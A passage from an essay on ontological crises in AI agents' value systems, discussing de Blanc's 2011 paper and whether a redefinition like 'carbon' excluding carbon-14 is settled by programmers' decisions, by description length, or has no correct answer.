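Asking for the right bridge may also be a mistake, because there may not be one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion of the 2011 paper, one commenter writes that upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms seems "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asks why de Blanc measures the fit between models with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. A formula that avoids description length can still contain choices like this one. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual examples for having a fairly obvious resolution, and describes a case that its author would not know how to resolve.

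If redefining carbon is partly a question of values, as Arbital holds, the people whose goal it is can settle the tie by deciding it, and their decision isn't evidence about some further fact. The calculation with the 80% judge then applies only to misunderstandings, such as a misheard answer. The agent shouldn't weigh a clear decision against a 40-bit difference in description length. If it did, a programmer who had decided to exclude carbon-14 would have to repeat that decision 33 times because the agent's language has a short instruction for counting protons.

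If nobody has settled the tie, and nobody would settle it the same way twice, it may have no correct answer. A weight of 0.8 on the inclusive bridge would then express, at most, how much the agent should care about one reading compared with the other, rather than a probability. Description length is a poor reason to care more about one reading. Two museums could adopt different rules for the ship without either being mistaken. Equal weights, or a compromise such as C, would be defensible for the same reason as an even split between two people with equal claims, although someone would still have to decide which bridges deserve weight.
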